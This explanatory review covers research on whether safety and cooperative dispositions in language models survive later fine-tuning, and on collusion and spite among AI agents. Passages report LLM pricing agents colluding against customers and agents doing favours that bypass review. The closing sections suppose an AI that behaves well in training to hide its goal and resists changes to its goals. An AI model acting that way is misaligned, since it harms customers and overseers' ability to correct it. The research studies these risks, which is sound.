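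Distillation transfers both dispositions and skills, and how much of each depends on which outputs people collect and which prompts they use. A competitor who wants a model that programs well will copy mostly skill. Shang and colleagues copied safety from a teacher model with little skill. Conversation has so far spread both good and bad dispositions, but Hsing and colleagues did not test whether the untrained agents also became more persuasive.

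## Which trained dispositions have survived further training?

Several trained dispositions have survived some further training. Models that learned good conduct in pretraining kept much of their advantage through ordinary post-training. Agents that learned to be cautious mostly stayed cautious after training for helpfulness. A model that OpenAI rewarded for traits such as honesty and fairness partly withstood training on harmful advice. None of these studies trained models to cooperate in games, but they are evidence against the claim that later training easily undoes any disposition.

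### Documents about well-behaved AI

A model trained on many accounts of AI systems behaving badly may behave the same way when told that it is an AI. *Alignment Pretraining* tested this with four 6.9-billion-parameter models whose pretraining text differed in how it described AI. One model had ordinary web text, and another had the same kind with most discussion of AI removed. The text for the other two included added synthetic news articles, research papers and stories about AI systems facing high-stakes choices, which made up about 1% of the total. The AI systems chose badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

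The test had 4,174 questions. Each described a situation and offered two actions, one of which would typically help an AI preserve itself, gain resources or avoid being shut down. The added documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions but not the other 1,503. Before post-training, the models chose the misaligned action this often:

| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
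|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about well-behaved AI helped just as much on questions they did not cover, so the model had learned something more general than a set of answers.

All four models then had the same post-training. They were fine-tuned on 2.15 million conversations, including about 150,000 on safety, and then trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to make the better one more likely relative to the worse. The models were then tested on the questions with matching documents, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model trained on documents about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, against 34% for the model trained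 on ordinary text. The gap between them had shrunk from 36 points to 25, so about 70% of it remained. This comparison is rough because the earlier test did not include the instruction.

The bad disposition did not last in the same way. After post-training, the model pretrained on text about badly behaved AI made fewer misaligned choices than the model pretrained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that post-training may more easily correct a behaviour that the model has already learned to represent clearly. A disposition learned in pretraining therefore won't necessarily last.

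The researchers also trained the finished models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. All four stayed about as misaligned as they had been at the end of post-training and showed no sign of the elasticity that Ji and colleagues describe. One of the four had been pretrained on ordinary text and had improved only through post-training, so a disposition can survive unrelated training without special pretraining.

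The results were very different when the researchers fine-tuned each of the four models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about sport. All four developed emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts behaving badly in unrelated situations. No pretraining text gave consistent protection.

### Safety in pretraining, and when to start

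In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used pretraining to teach models with 1.7 billion parameters to handle harmful requests. They rated web pages for harmfulness and had another model rewrite the milder ones to explain the dangers. They turned the worst pages into moral lessons and into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request. They then gave every model the same post-training, which included examples of refusals, and finally fine-tuned it on school mathematics.

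Before the mathematics training, all the models seemed about equally safe. Afterwards, they complied with harmful requests at very different rates:

| Pretraining text | Compliance after mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Safest text plus rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| The above plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The above plus moral lessons | 20.0% |

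A test right after post-training would not have shown these differences. Removing all harmful text made the model less safe, perhaps because it had never learned what a harmful request looks like.

The paper's main result, a lower figure of 8.4%, depends on an extra safeguard. During pretraining, the researchers inserted a warning tag into harmful text. As the finished model writes, a search program compares several continuations and discards the half with the highest predicted chance of leading to the tag. Anyone who has the model's weights can turn the search off, so the 20.0% figure is a better measure of the disposition itself. The tag still gives some evidence about the effect of training stage. When a model learned it only in fine-tuning, compliance after the mathematics training was about 30%, compared with about 8% when it learned the tag in pretraining.

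The best time to introduce safety material during pretraining can depend on how the model generates its answers. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, began with safe text only and introduced the rewritten text and refusals after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining, or not at all. They then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics. Models that started at about 20% were safest when they wrote answers in the ordinary way, but with the tag search, those that started at the beginning were safest. An earlier start also meant more safety material in total, but more material did not consistently make the models safer, so the timing seems to matter too. The safety material did not visibly harm general skills. Models that had it from the start averaged 37.2% on seven tests, compared with 36.1% for models that never had it.

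Sam and colleagues fine-tuned for only one pass through the mathematics problems, so some of the damage they measured may be temporary. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that longer training on the same task mostly reversed such losses.

Training on documents about well-behaved AI can also work well when it starts late. In *Alignment Pretraining*, a model trained on these documents only in an extra stage at the end, about 1% of its training, chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time after post-training. A model trained on them throughout, with about ten times as many tokens of them, did so 13.2% of the time. A developer could therefore add a disposition to an existing pretrained model without starting again. The drawback was a drop of 2 to 4 percentage points in average scores on seven tests of general skill.

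### Caution in agents that use tools

The dispositions above concern what a model says or chooses in a single answer. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, studied agents that use simulated tools, such as email or medical records, to carry out multi-step tasks. Most of the requests were legitimate but risky. In one, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of a diabetes drug without giving the new dose. Before safety training, a Qwen model guessed a dose and changed the record. Afterwards, it asked the user for the dose.

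Plaut ran 27 models on 144 tasks, and two of the models gave every attempt separate safety and helpfulness scores from 0 to 3. He then used DPO to train four open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on pairs of attempts whose scores differed by at least 2 points. He trained some for safety and then helpfulness, some in the opposite order, and some for only one of the two. He used half the tasks for training and half for testing, and the model whose scores guided the training never judged the test.

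He measured how much of the safety training persisted with this formula:

persistence = (S,H − H) / (S − H)

Here S is the safety score after safety training alone, H is the score after helpfulness training alone, and S,H is the score after safety training followed by helpfulness training. In an invented example where S is 2.5, H is 1.5 and S,H is 2.34, persistence is 0.84 / 1.0, or 84%. This formula uses the model trained only for helpfulness as its baseline, while the earlier retention formula uses the untrained model. If the untrained model had scored 1.6, retention would be 0.74 / 0.9, or 82%.

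Models trained for safety and then for helpfulness kept 84% of the safety gain on average, with individual models keeping between 64% and 105%. In the opposite order, only 4% to 11% of the helpfulness gain remained after safety training, depending on how far the training let the models move from their starting point.

The helpfulness score mixes skill and disposition, so this result doesn't establish that a disposition outlasted a skill. An agent scores higher for using its tools correctly, which takes skill, and for going ahead without asking, which is a disposition. Safety training may have made the agents less willing to act without reducing their skill.

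Plaut also found that trained models that gained more safety generally lost more helpfulness. The changes fell close to a downward-sloping line that accounted for 77% of the variation (R² = 0.77), and even training for both at once produced a point on the same line. The training data contained better strategies, such as looking up the missing information and then acting, but the smaller models did not learn to do this. GPT-5.1 scored well on both measures.

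The trade-off suggests that the helpfulness training put some pressure on caution, but not much. Plaut thinks a cautious model may already be close to a local optimum for helpfulness, where small changes bring little improvement. He also hasn't ruled out that his helpfulness training was ineffective. The experiment covers one set of tasks and one training method, and a stronger method might remove more of the caution.

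### Rewarding good conduct in many fields

Reinforcement learning can strengthen good dispositions as well as make a model selfish. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026). They described 15 traits, including truthfulness, willingness to accept correction, awareness of unequal power and fairness based on rules that could apply to everyone. A language model then generated difficult conversations in 12 fields, such as health, law, business and engineering, with criteria for a good response. These conversations made up 5% of the reinforcement learning. A comparison model had the same amount of training on ordinary material alone.

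The trained model did better on 44 of 53 tests of alignment and beneficial behaviour, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. When the researchers rewarded good conduct only in conversations about health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests in other areas, such as cheating on programming tasks. Rewarding ordinary helpfulness in the same conversations brought no significant improvement, so the gain came from rewarding good conduct rather than from the subject matter.

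The trained model also refused more often than the comparison model: 23.9% of the time against 13.2% on the alignment tests, and 2.7% against 1.5% in everyday conversations. But among questions that both models answered, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

They tested persistence in two ways. The first used prompts and no further training. An instruction to give bad medical advice lowered the comparison model's average score on five health tests from 0.395 to 0.144, and the trained model's from 0.455 to 0.336. Both models responded about equally well to an instruction to be careful and helpful, so the trained model had not become harder to steer in general.

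For the second test, the researchers fine-tuned models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. The table shows how far each score fell:

| Test | Model before reinforcement learning | Model trained on beneficial traits |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (general health advice) | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
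| Following OpenAI's written standards | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The trained model learned to give bad medical advice almost as thoroughly as the other model, but its behaviour in other fields worsened much less. The disposition therefore protected the model mainly outside the field where the new training directly opposed it.

Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in this test. They compared the trained model with a version from before any reinforcement learning, not with the model that had the same amount of ordinary reinforcement learning. A long period of reinforcement learning on anything might make a model's behaviour harder to change. If so, the beneficial traits would explain less of the trained model's resistance to change.

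Even so, the result differs from that of *Alignment Pretraining*, where training on documents about well-behaved AI gave no consistent protection against similar medical advice. The OpenAI model practised good conduct and was rewarded for it, while the other model was mostly trained on text about it. But the two studies also used different models and tests, so we can't tell whether practice explains the different results.

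### Values in Olmo 3, stage by stage

Ordinary post-training can instill a disposition and soon weaken it. This happened in Olmo 3, an open model whose developer published every training stage. Researchers gave the seven-billion-parameter version 43,960 questions, each requiring a choice between two values, and ranked 265 values at each stage.

The pretrained model gave little weight to safety-related values. Supervised fine-tuning moved these values up the ranking, partly through examples that taught the model to refuse harmful requests. Training on preferences with DPO then reversed part of that rise, and the finished model gave safety fairly low priority. The last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, changed the values little, and less than the earlier stages did.

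The models in *Alignment Pretraining* went through much the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO as Olmo 3. The model trained on text about well-behaved AI became only slightly more misaligned, so its disposition held up better than Olmo 3's safety values. But the two tests measure different things. Many of Olmo 3's safety values depend on whether the model refuses, and refusal can change without much change in a model's views on how an AI should use power.

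### Protecting a disposition during later training

Two of the methods that limit the loss of skills can also protect a disposition. One is a penalty for moving away from the original model:

loss = task loss + λ · D_KL(new model ‖ original model)

D_KL is the measure introduced earlier of how much two probability distributions differ, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The other method is to mix examples of the desired behaviour into the new training data.

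Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared several methods for letting models learn from narrowly harmful data without becoming misaligned elsewhere. One method, a penalty applied during training, reduced the wider misalignment by about 95%. But it prevented the models from learning the harder levels of a task whose logic differed greatly from what they already knew.

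Mixing in examples was the best method overall, provided the researchers chose examples that a misaligned model predicted much less accurately than an aligned model did. The models could still learn the new task, but each added example adds training time.

Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues had less success when they mixed about 300 examples of good conduct into Qwen3-8B's training on harmful medical advice. The model learned to behave well on those examples but still became misaligned elsewhere. Giving the examples enough weight to prevent this made the model worse at the new task. Penalizing changes to the model's answers on the same examples worked better, although with every method they tried, preserving alignment meant some loss of new learning.

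The protective examples also have to resemble the behaviour at risk. In another experiment, Azarbal and colleagues taught a small Gemma model to find greatest common divisors. In some of the training data, users proposed a correct answer and the assistant agreed. Although the data contained no wrong proposals, the model began to agree with wrong answers too, even about medicine and capital cities. Adding examples in which the assistant corrected mistakes about capital cities did not stop the model from agreeing with wrong answers about common divisors; only examples about common divisors did.

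A third approach is to leave out the training examples that cause the damage. *DataShield* (2026) describes several ways to find them, such as looking for harmless examples that a model represents internally in much the same way as harmful ones. Removing examples leaves the model with less material to learn the new task from.

### The training objective and the amount of training

Even with the same data, the result of further training can depend on the training objective, the quantity that training tries to improve. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) compared six objectives on tasks in mathematics, engineering, law and cybersecurity, then tested the models with five kinds of prompt designed to get around their safeguards.

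After 25,000 to 50,000 tokens of training, the choice of training objective made little difference to safety. By 200,000 to 400,000 tokens, it made a clear difference in some tests. Llama-3.1-8B became steadily easier to manipulate under ordinary supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO). It resisted manipulation better under odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which combines supervised fine-tuning on good answers with a comparison between safe and unsafe ones.

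Safety again came with some loss of learning. After 800,000 tokens of training on school mathematics, the ORPO model complied with 8.7% of the harmful requests and solved 60.0% of the problems. The model trained with inoculation prompting complied with 9.3% and solved 73.5%. Inoculation prompting includes some training prompts that openly ask for bad behaviour, so that the model associates the behaviour with being asked for it and is less likely to show it otherwise.

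The differences are smaller when averaged over all five kinds of prompt and all amounts of training. For the mathematics task, average compliance was 6.8% with ORPO, 8.5% with supervised fine-tuning and 11.5% with a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty did worst on this measure, even though Vennemeyer and colleagues recommend it for limiting the damage in longer training. On the other three tasks, the averages for all six objectives were too close to tell apart.

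The penalty did better on a personality test. With 400,000 tokens or more, models trained by supervised fine-tuning, DPO or inoculation prompting agreed more often with statements expressing traits such as narcissism. Models trained with ORPO or the penalty showed no significant change. A method can therefore preserve one disposition and not another, and developers need to test for the specific disposition they want to preserve.

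### Which conditions favour survival

The table sorts the main cases by when the model learned the disposition and whether later training opposed it.

| Disposition | Where the model learned it | Later training | Did it oppose the disposition? | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing aligned actions (*Alignment Pretraining*) | Pretraining, many kinds of document | Ordinary post-training | Not directly | About 70% of the lead over the ordinary model |
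| Same | Same | Programming and multiple-choice questions | No | Nearly all |
| Same | Same | Narrow harmful advice | Yes | No consistent advantage |
| Refusing harmful requests (Maini and colleagues) | Pretraining, several kinds of text | School mathematics | No | 20.0% compliance, against 38.8% with ordinary text |
| Caution with tools (Plaut) | DPO, 72 tasks | DPO for helpfulness | Partly | 84% of the gain |
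| Fifteen beneficial traits (Jagadeesh and colleagues) | Reinforcement learning, 12 fields | Bad medical advice | Yes | Little protection in health, much more elsewhere |

Whether later training opposed a disposition explains these results better than the stage at which the model learned it. The same pretrained disposition survived hundreds of millions of tokens of neutral training but then gave no protection against narrow harmful training. Plaut's agents learned caution late and kept most of it. However, the later training in the table also differed in method and amount, and none of these experiments separates the effect of stage from the effect of the kind of trait.

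Breadth seems to help too. Maini and colleagues got better results with each new kind of material, and the model with 15 traits held up best in fields that the harmful training didn't touch. Nobody has yet compared broad and narrow training with the same number of examples, the same method and the same harmful training afterwards.

### When defection pays

These results are fairly encouraging for cases where the later training is unrelated to cooperation. Nemotron-Cascade likewise kept most of its gain in cooperation through training on mathematics and code. A developer who taught cooperation through varied games, documents and conversations could reasonably expect much of it to survive later training on programming.

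Training on a social dilemma is harder to withstand, because the reward itself may favour defection. A penalty for moving away from the original model would limit the change but might not prevent it. If a model plays single rounds and training maximises its score minus λ times the penalty, the best it can do is given by a standard result:

new odds of defecting = original odds × e^(g/λ)

Here g is the gain from defecting, which is 1 point with Tennant and colleagues' payoffs, and e is about 2.718. Suppose the model originally defects 5% of the time, so its odds of defecting are 0.05 / 0.95.

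| Strength of the penalty, λ | Defection after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 28% |
| 0.25 | 74% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% |

Tennant and colleagues used a penalty of this kind, and their model with the selfish reward still defected almost every time. A stronger penalty would also hold back honest moves, because the formula applies to any move that earns an extra point. If the model had a 5% chance of making a clever but honest offer that earned 1 point more, the penalty would hold back that offer as much as it would defection. A developer could apply the penalty only to prompts about cooperation, but this doesn't help when the new task is itself a social dilemma.

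A firmer disposition offers more protection. If the model originally defected only 0.1% of the time, a penalty with λ = 0.25 would keep defection to about 5%, not 74%. Near-perfect cooperation might also last under reinforcement learning without a penalty, because the model learns only from moves it makes. At its original rate, it would defect about five times in 5,000 decisions, roughly the number Tennant and colleagues used, so it would have little chance to learn that defection earns more reward. Supervised fine-tuning removes this protection because the developer can supply examples of defection.

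Mixing in cooperative examples should help most if they resemble the new task. Examples from a public goods game might not protect a model that is learning to bargain over prices, just as corrections about capital cities didn't protect Azarbal and colleagues' model in mathematics. Cooperative examples would also counteract the reward whenever the new task rewards defection.

The developer can avoid this conflict by switching to repeated games against partners that punish defection. In these games, a model can raise its own score by continuing to cooperate, as did the agents that learned to play against Piche and colleagues' conditional cooperators.

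## Is work on dispositions low-risk, and is it worth doing if the results fade?

People who call work on cooperative dispositions low-risk usually mean that it adds few dangerous skills and that developers can undo their mistakes. Both are roughly true of the experiments so far. But a model can do harm without gaining any new skill, for example by cooperating with other AI systems at people's expense.

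### Spillover, exploitation and reversibility

Cooperation training barely changed the scores of Mistral-7B and Qwen3-14B on mathematics and programming tests, but those tests don't measure the most worrying skills. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Back-fire Risks*, a unit of an online course, lists punishment as a dual-use skill. Social norms collapse if nobody can punish violations, but an agent that is good at punishing can also use that skill for extortion.

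A developer can avoid teaching such skills by training a model to cooperate whatever happens, but the resulting agent is easy to exploit, like Piche and colleagues' unconditional cooperators. Projects with less spillover therefore tend to produce agents that are easier to exploit.

An agent may also lose out because others know it is peaceful. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) consider the risk that competitors will offer worse deals to an AI that has become less inclined to harm them. They expect the effect to be small, because competitors often can't observe an AI's preferences or have already committed to a course of action.

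The same methods can also produce selfish agents, as Lu and colleagues showed with GPT-4o. This adds little risk, since anyone who wants a selfish agent can reward it for its own score. Methods for steering how another agent learns are more worrying, because Garcia Segura and colleagues' shaper used one to take almost everything from its opponent.

Mistakes are easiest to reverse when a developer hosts the model and can retrain or withdraw it, whereas published weights can't be recalled. If agents are already working together, changing their incentives may not be enough to change their behavior. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) found that pairs of agents kept colluding after the reward for it stopped, but not after their memories were erased.

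### When cooperation becomes collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines AI collusion as unwanted cooperation between AI systems. Collusion usually means secret cooperation at others' expense, such as an agreement between firms to keep prices high. The Cooperative AI Foundation notes that no clear technical line separates collusion from other cooperation. Two sellers deciding whether to undercut each other face a prisoner's dilemma, but the payoff table doesn't include their customers. Learning to cooperate in such games therefore doesn't teach a model when it shouldn't cooperate.

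Simple pricing software may already collude. German petrol stations began widely adopting adaptive pricing algorithms in 2017. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% across all markets with competition.

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested language models in a simulated market with four sellers. He told each model to maximise its long-run profit, showed it the prices from the last 20 rounds, and gave it no way to communicate. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. If all four sellers charged the monopoly price, each earned 0.20 per round. A seller that undercut the others at 1.50 earned 0.34 and left them with 0.08 each, so the sellers faced a social dilemma. The table shows averages over the last 50 of 200 rounds, across 20 runs per model. A collusion score of 0%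 means competitive profits and 100% means monopoly profits.

| Model running all four sellers | Collusion score | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% | 1.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 72% | 2.29 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 24% | 1.51 |
| GPT-5 Nano | −15% | 2.62 |

Claude and Gemini mentioned cooperating or coordinating in their notes to themselves in about half of all rounds, while GPT-5 Nano almost never did. Two of these models also played Affonso's games, where Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated about 40% of the time and GPT-5 Nano 1.5%. The more cooperative model colluded more, but two models are too few to establish a pattern.

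However, a lack of cooperation didn't protect customers. GPT-5 Nano's sellers followed each other's prices up past the point where higher prices bring in more profit, so their customers paid the most. Training a model to cooperate also need not make it collude more. Lu and colleagues' Kantian sellers charged less than GPT-4o did before its training.

Real competitors may use different models, and the evidence is mixed on whether this makes collusion harder. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), a patient seller and one that cared only about immediate profit settled on a price of $1.65, below the collusive benchmark of $1.80. But when Lee mixed models from different companies, the average collusion score did not fall significantly, and markets with two Gemini and two Claude sellers scored 92%, higher than markets with either model alone.

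Telling agents not to collude may not be enough. Lee cites an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which outside enforcement reduced collusion but a written prohibition did not. The type of penalty may matter too. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) points out that damages grow with the harm to customers, while a fixed fine stays the same however long the overcharging lasts.

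Collusion can also weaken oversight, because several methods for keeping AI safe use one system to check another and fail if the two cooperate. Agents can weaken oversight without a selfish motive. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) found that agents did each other unselfish favours that bypassed review, and that 43.7% of the favours completed on tasks containing a trap harmed a team that wasn't present.

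### What a good test result can hide

Sellers may keep prices high by punishing anyone who undercuts them, or they may just have a habit of charging that much. The price alone doesn't show which. To find out, Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, copied a running market with two sellers, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price for a single round, and compared the other seller's next price with its price in the original. If both charge 1.81 and one is forced down to 1.63, the other fully matches the cut by also charging 1.63 in the next round.

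The researchers used reinforcement learning to train copies of a small Qwen model against different opponents. Some copies faced a tit-for-tat opponent and learned to keep prices high. Others faced an opponent that cheated by undercutting, and learned to match its cuts. When agents were later paired with copies of themselves, both kinds could earn about 96% of the possible gain from collusion. But the agents trained against tit-for-tat ignored a forced price cut, while those trained against the cheater matched it in full. The matching result was less reliable, since only four of nine training runs produced agents that enforced high prices.

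The agents that matched price cuts were playing tit-for-tat, a form of conditional cooperation that protects an agent from exploitation. Among sellers, it also protects a cartel by making undercutting unprofitable. Making agents harder to exploit can therefore make collusion more stable, so a developer can't remove both risks just by adjusting how readily a model cooperates. The model also has to detect when cooperation harms someone outside the game.

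Tests of cooperation can mislead too, because the result may depend on how many past rounds a model can see. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B, without reasoning, cooperated in 99.1% of moves in the prisoner's dilemma when it could see one past round, but only 25.3% when it could see 80. A developer who tested it with short histories and then gave it a long-running job could badly misjudge how it would behave. Work on dispositions therefore carries a risk even when the training itself does no harm, because people may give a model more responsibility after it scores well.

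### The value of a disposition that fades

A short-lived disposition can still be worth installing. The following calculation is only an illustration, since nobody has measured how much trained cooperation passes from one generation of models to the next. Suppose cooperation training brings a benefit b in the first generation, and each new generation keeps a share s of what the previous one had. The total benefit of one installation is:

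b + sb + s²b + … = b / (1 − s)

If s is 0.25, the total is 1.33b, so three quarters of the value comes from the first generation. If s is 0.9, the total is 10b.

A developer can also repeat the training for every new model. If this costs c each time, the net benefit is b − c per generation, however quickly the disposition fades. With b = 100 and c = 20, the net benefit over five generations is:

| | s = 0.25 | s = 0.9 |
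|---|---|---|
| Train once | 113 | 390 |
| Train every generation | 400 | 400 |

Skipping one round of training saves c but loses (1 − s)b in that generation. When s is 0.25, the loss is 75 and the saving only 20, so the developer does better to train every generation. When s is 0.9, the loss after one generation is only 10, so the developer does better to wait. Training only the first and fourth generations then gives a net benefit of 421.

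If cooperative dispositions fade fast, developers will have to keep repeating the training, as they already do with other parts of post-training. Later rounds may take less work, because even if a model loses its disposition, the developer keeps the training data, the tests and the knowledge of what worked.

All this depends on the developer choosing to repeat the training. Affonso found that cooperation diverged between developers and between model generations, which suggests that few developers treat cooperation as a fixed target. Someone who modifies an open-weight model to win negotiations has no reason to restore cooperation, so for such models the relevant figure is the value of training it once.

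Installing a disposition only once also looks worse if later models matter more. Suppose the benefit of a fully cooperative model starts at 100 and doubles with every generation. Over five generations, a permanent disposition would be worth 3,100, while one with s = 0.25 would be worth about 194, or 6% of that. Early work on a fading disposition would miss most of the possible benefit unless somebody kept renewing it.

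Forethought's *The importance of AI character* argues that working out what characters AI systems should have, and persuading companies to give them those characters, is among the most valuable things people can do today. The calculation supports this most strongly for companies that would keep up the training. Persuading a company to make cooperation a permanent requirement may be worth more than finding a way to make one model's cooperation last.

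### Durable errors

The same formula applies to mistakes. If a badly chosen disposition does harm h in the first generation and nobody corrects it, the total harm is h / (1 − s), which is ten times the initial harm at s = 0.9. Making dispositions more durable increases the benefit of good ones and the damage from bad ones by the same factor, so it is worthwhile only if developers are fairly sure they have chosen well.

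AI developers have reason to doubt that their current behavioural standards will suit later models. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* points out that OpenAI writes its standards for models up to three months ahead, and that Anthropic expects its own to change in important ways. If these standards carry over anyway, much more capable systems may follow rules written for weaker ones. This could happen most easily during a rapid series of improvements, when people under pressure would tend to keep the previous model's standards as a safe default.

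Forethought suggests looking for behaviour that would be good in almost any circumstances, such as deep and consistent honesty, but concedes that few behaviours qualify. It therefore also recommends making standards easier to change. A company could write alternative standards in advance, prepare training data and tests for them, and try them out on models that only its staff use.

Cooperation is a good candidate for such preparation, because a tendency to return favours may help agents that share a task but cause harm when the same agents set prices. To some extent, a disposition may be able to last and still be open to correction. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained an OpenAI model on beneficial traits, and it resisted harmful instructions without becoming harder to steer in general.

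### Preventing spite early in training

One argument for working on dispositions now is that some of them might become permanent. In *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) consider an advanced AI that acquires a goal its developers did not intend. At some point the AI understands that it is in training and starts to behave well only so that it can pursue its own goal later. From then on, rewarding good behaviour does little to change the goal. Before then, fairly coarse changes to training might still make the goal less dangerous.

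They are most concerned about spite, a desire to frustrate what others want for its own sake. A spiteful agent counts its opponent's losses as gains, so it minds conflict less and may fight when both sides would have done better to settle.

They argue that developers can predict whether training favours spite without predicting the AI's exact goal. Suppose two agents would each score 10, and the developer keeps whichever scores higher. If one sabotages the other, lowering its own score to 9 and its rival's to 7, it wins despite scoring worse than before. If the developer instead selected agents by their own scores, sabotage would lose the agent a point and gain it nothing. Selecting by relative score therefore encourages agents to harm each other, whatever they come to care about.

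Macé and colleagues suggest other changes of this kind. Developers could replace games in which one player's gain is the other's loss with tasks that teach the same skills, or filter out human examples of pointless revenge. These changes may take little effort, but they have to leave agents able to punish when punishment is justified. Researchers don't yet have good tests to distinguish deterrence from vengefulness.

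The argument relies on a specific kind of durability. Macé and colleagues describe two possibilities:

- **The order of training matters a great deal.** An AI begins with a collection of simple motives, which later settle into a lasting goal. Developers must be able to influence the early motives predictably, and those motives must shape the final goal.
- **The order matters little.** The final goal depends on what the training rewards and on what kinds of solution neural networks tend to find. Less spiteful rewards then help only if networks don't tend towards hidden goals in the first place, and if the goal they learn carries over to new situations as intended.

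In either case, the authors expect a preference to last longer than other behaviour once it has formed, because an agent that wants something has a reason to resist changes to what it wants. In the earlier calculation, s would be close to 1 for a system that protects its own goals. It is uncertain whether an early influence survives until that preference forms.

Some evidence supports the first steps. Tran and Yu's pricing agents learned different behaviour depending on what their training opponents rewarded, so the structure of a game can help predict behaviour. In *Alignment Pretraining*, a good disposition from pretraining survived ordinary post-training, but a bad one did not. Neither study involved a model hiding a goal, so the main assumption remains untested. Macé and colleagues say they are not confident that the approach will work.

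One objection is that this work can wait until trustworthy AI assistants can do it faster. Clifton and colleagues would leave to such assistants whatever can safely wait, but they argue that by the time AI systems can help, those systems may already have harmful goals that nobody can correct. They also accept that general research on alignment, which tries to make AI do what its overseers want, might reduce conflict more than this work would.

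### Making cooperation pay

Another approach is to change the rules under which agents interact, rather than their dispositions. Tewolde argues that an open system of agents from many companies can't rely on moral training, because nobody can ensure that every participant has had it. Good rules can make cooperation the best choice even for a selfish agent.

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four kinds of rules, which they call mechanisms. Six language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the prisoner's dilemma, the traveller's dilemma, a trust game and a three-player public goods game. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points. They ran every combination of players three times and collected more than 50,000 decisions.

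The mechanisms work as follows, with payoffs of 3 for defecting on a cooperator, 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection and 0 for the victim:

- **Repetition.** The same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round. By the formula for grim trigger, cooperation can pay if this probability is at least (3 − 2) / (3 − 1), or 50%.
- **Reputation.** Players change partners but can see how a new partner behaved before. One version also shows the records of the partner's earlier partners, and so on.
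- **Mediation.** A player may let a mediator choose for it. The mediator could, for example, cooperate if both players delegate and defect for a player who delegates alone.
- **Contracts.** Players agree on payments that depend on what they do. If a defector must pay a cooperator 2 points, defecting on a cooperator earns 1 instead of 3, and the victim gets 2 instead of 0. Cooperating then earns 2 and defecting 1, whatever the other player does.

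For mediation and contracts, every model proposed a version and the players voted on which to use.

The results below for all four games are on one scale, where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation of selection that began with equal numbers of each model. Over 1,000 steps, the models that earned more became more common.

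| Mechanism | Average payoff | Average payoff after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.321 | not measured |
| Reputation, longer chain of records | 0.227 | not measured |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Selection favoured cooperation when there was a mechanism, but without one it eliminated GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated. Mechanisms therefore have an important advantage over trained dispositions, which competition may weaken. But the simulation only changed how common each existing model was. It didn't train any model on its own score, so we don't know whether further training would have the same effect.

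Mechanisms also work better when models have strategic skill. GPT-4o scored only 0.243 under mediation, compared with more than 0.85 for Claude and both versions of Gemini. It sometimes identified delegating as its best option but then picked an action at random to stay unpredictable. If strategic skills persist and improve while dispositions fade, mechanisms should work better over time.

### What the mechanisms require

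Each mechanism needs something that real agents may not have. Repetition requires partners who expect to meet again and don't know which meeting will be the last. Reputation requires reliable records and a way to identify agents, so that a cheat can't return under a new name. A mediator must have everyone's trust and follow its published plan. Contracts require someone to verify what each agent did and enforce the payments, and they don't work well if money can't make up for the loss.

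These mechanisms don't guarantee cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues proved that each one can support any outcome that all the players prefer to an equilibrium of the original game, provided that repeated games are likely enough to continue and that reputation includes the longer chain of records. But universal defection remains an equilibrium. The models did worst with reputation, where they had to interpret their partners' histories and often expressed uncertainty about those partners' intentions. Tewolde cautions that other versions of the same mechanisms might rank differently.

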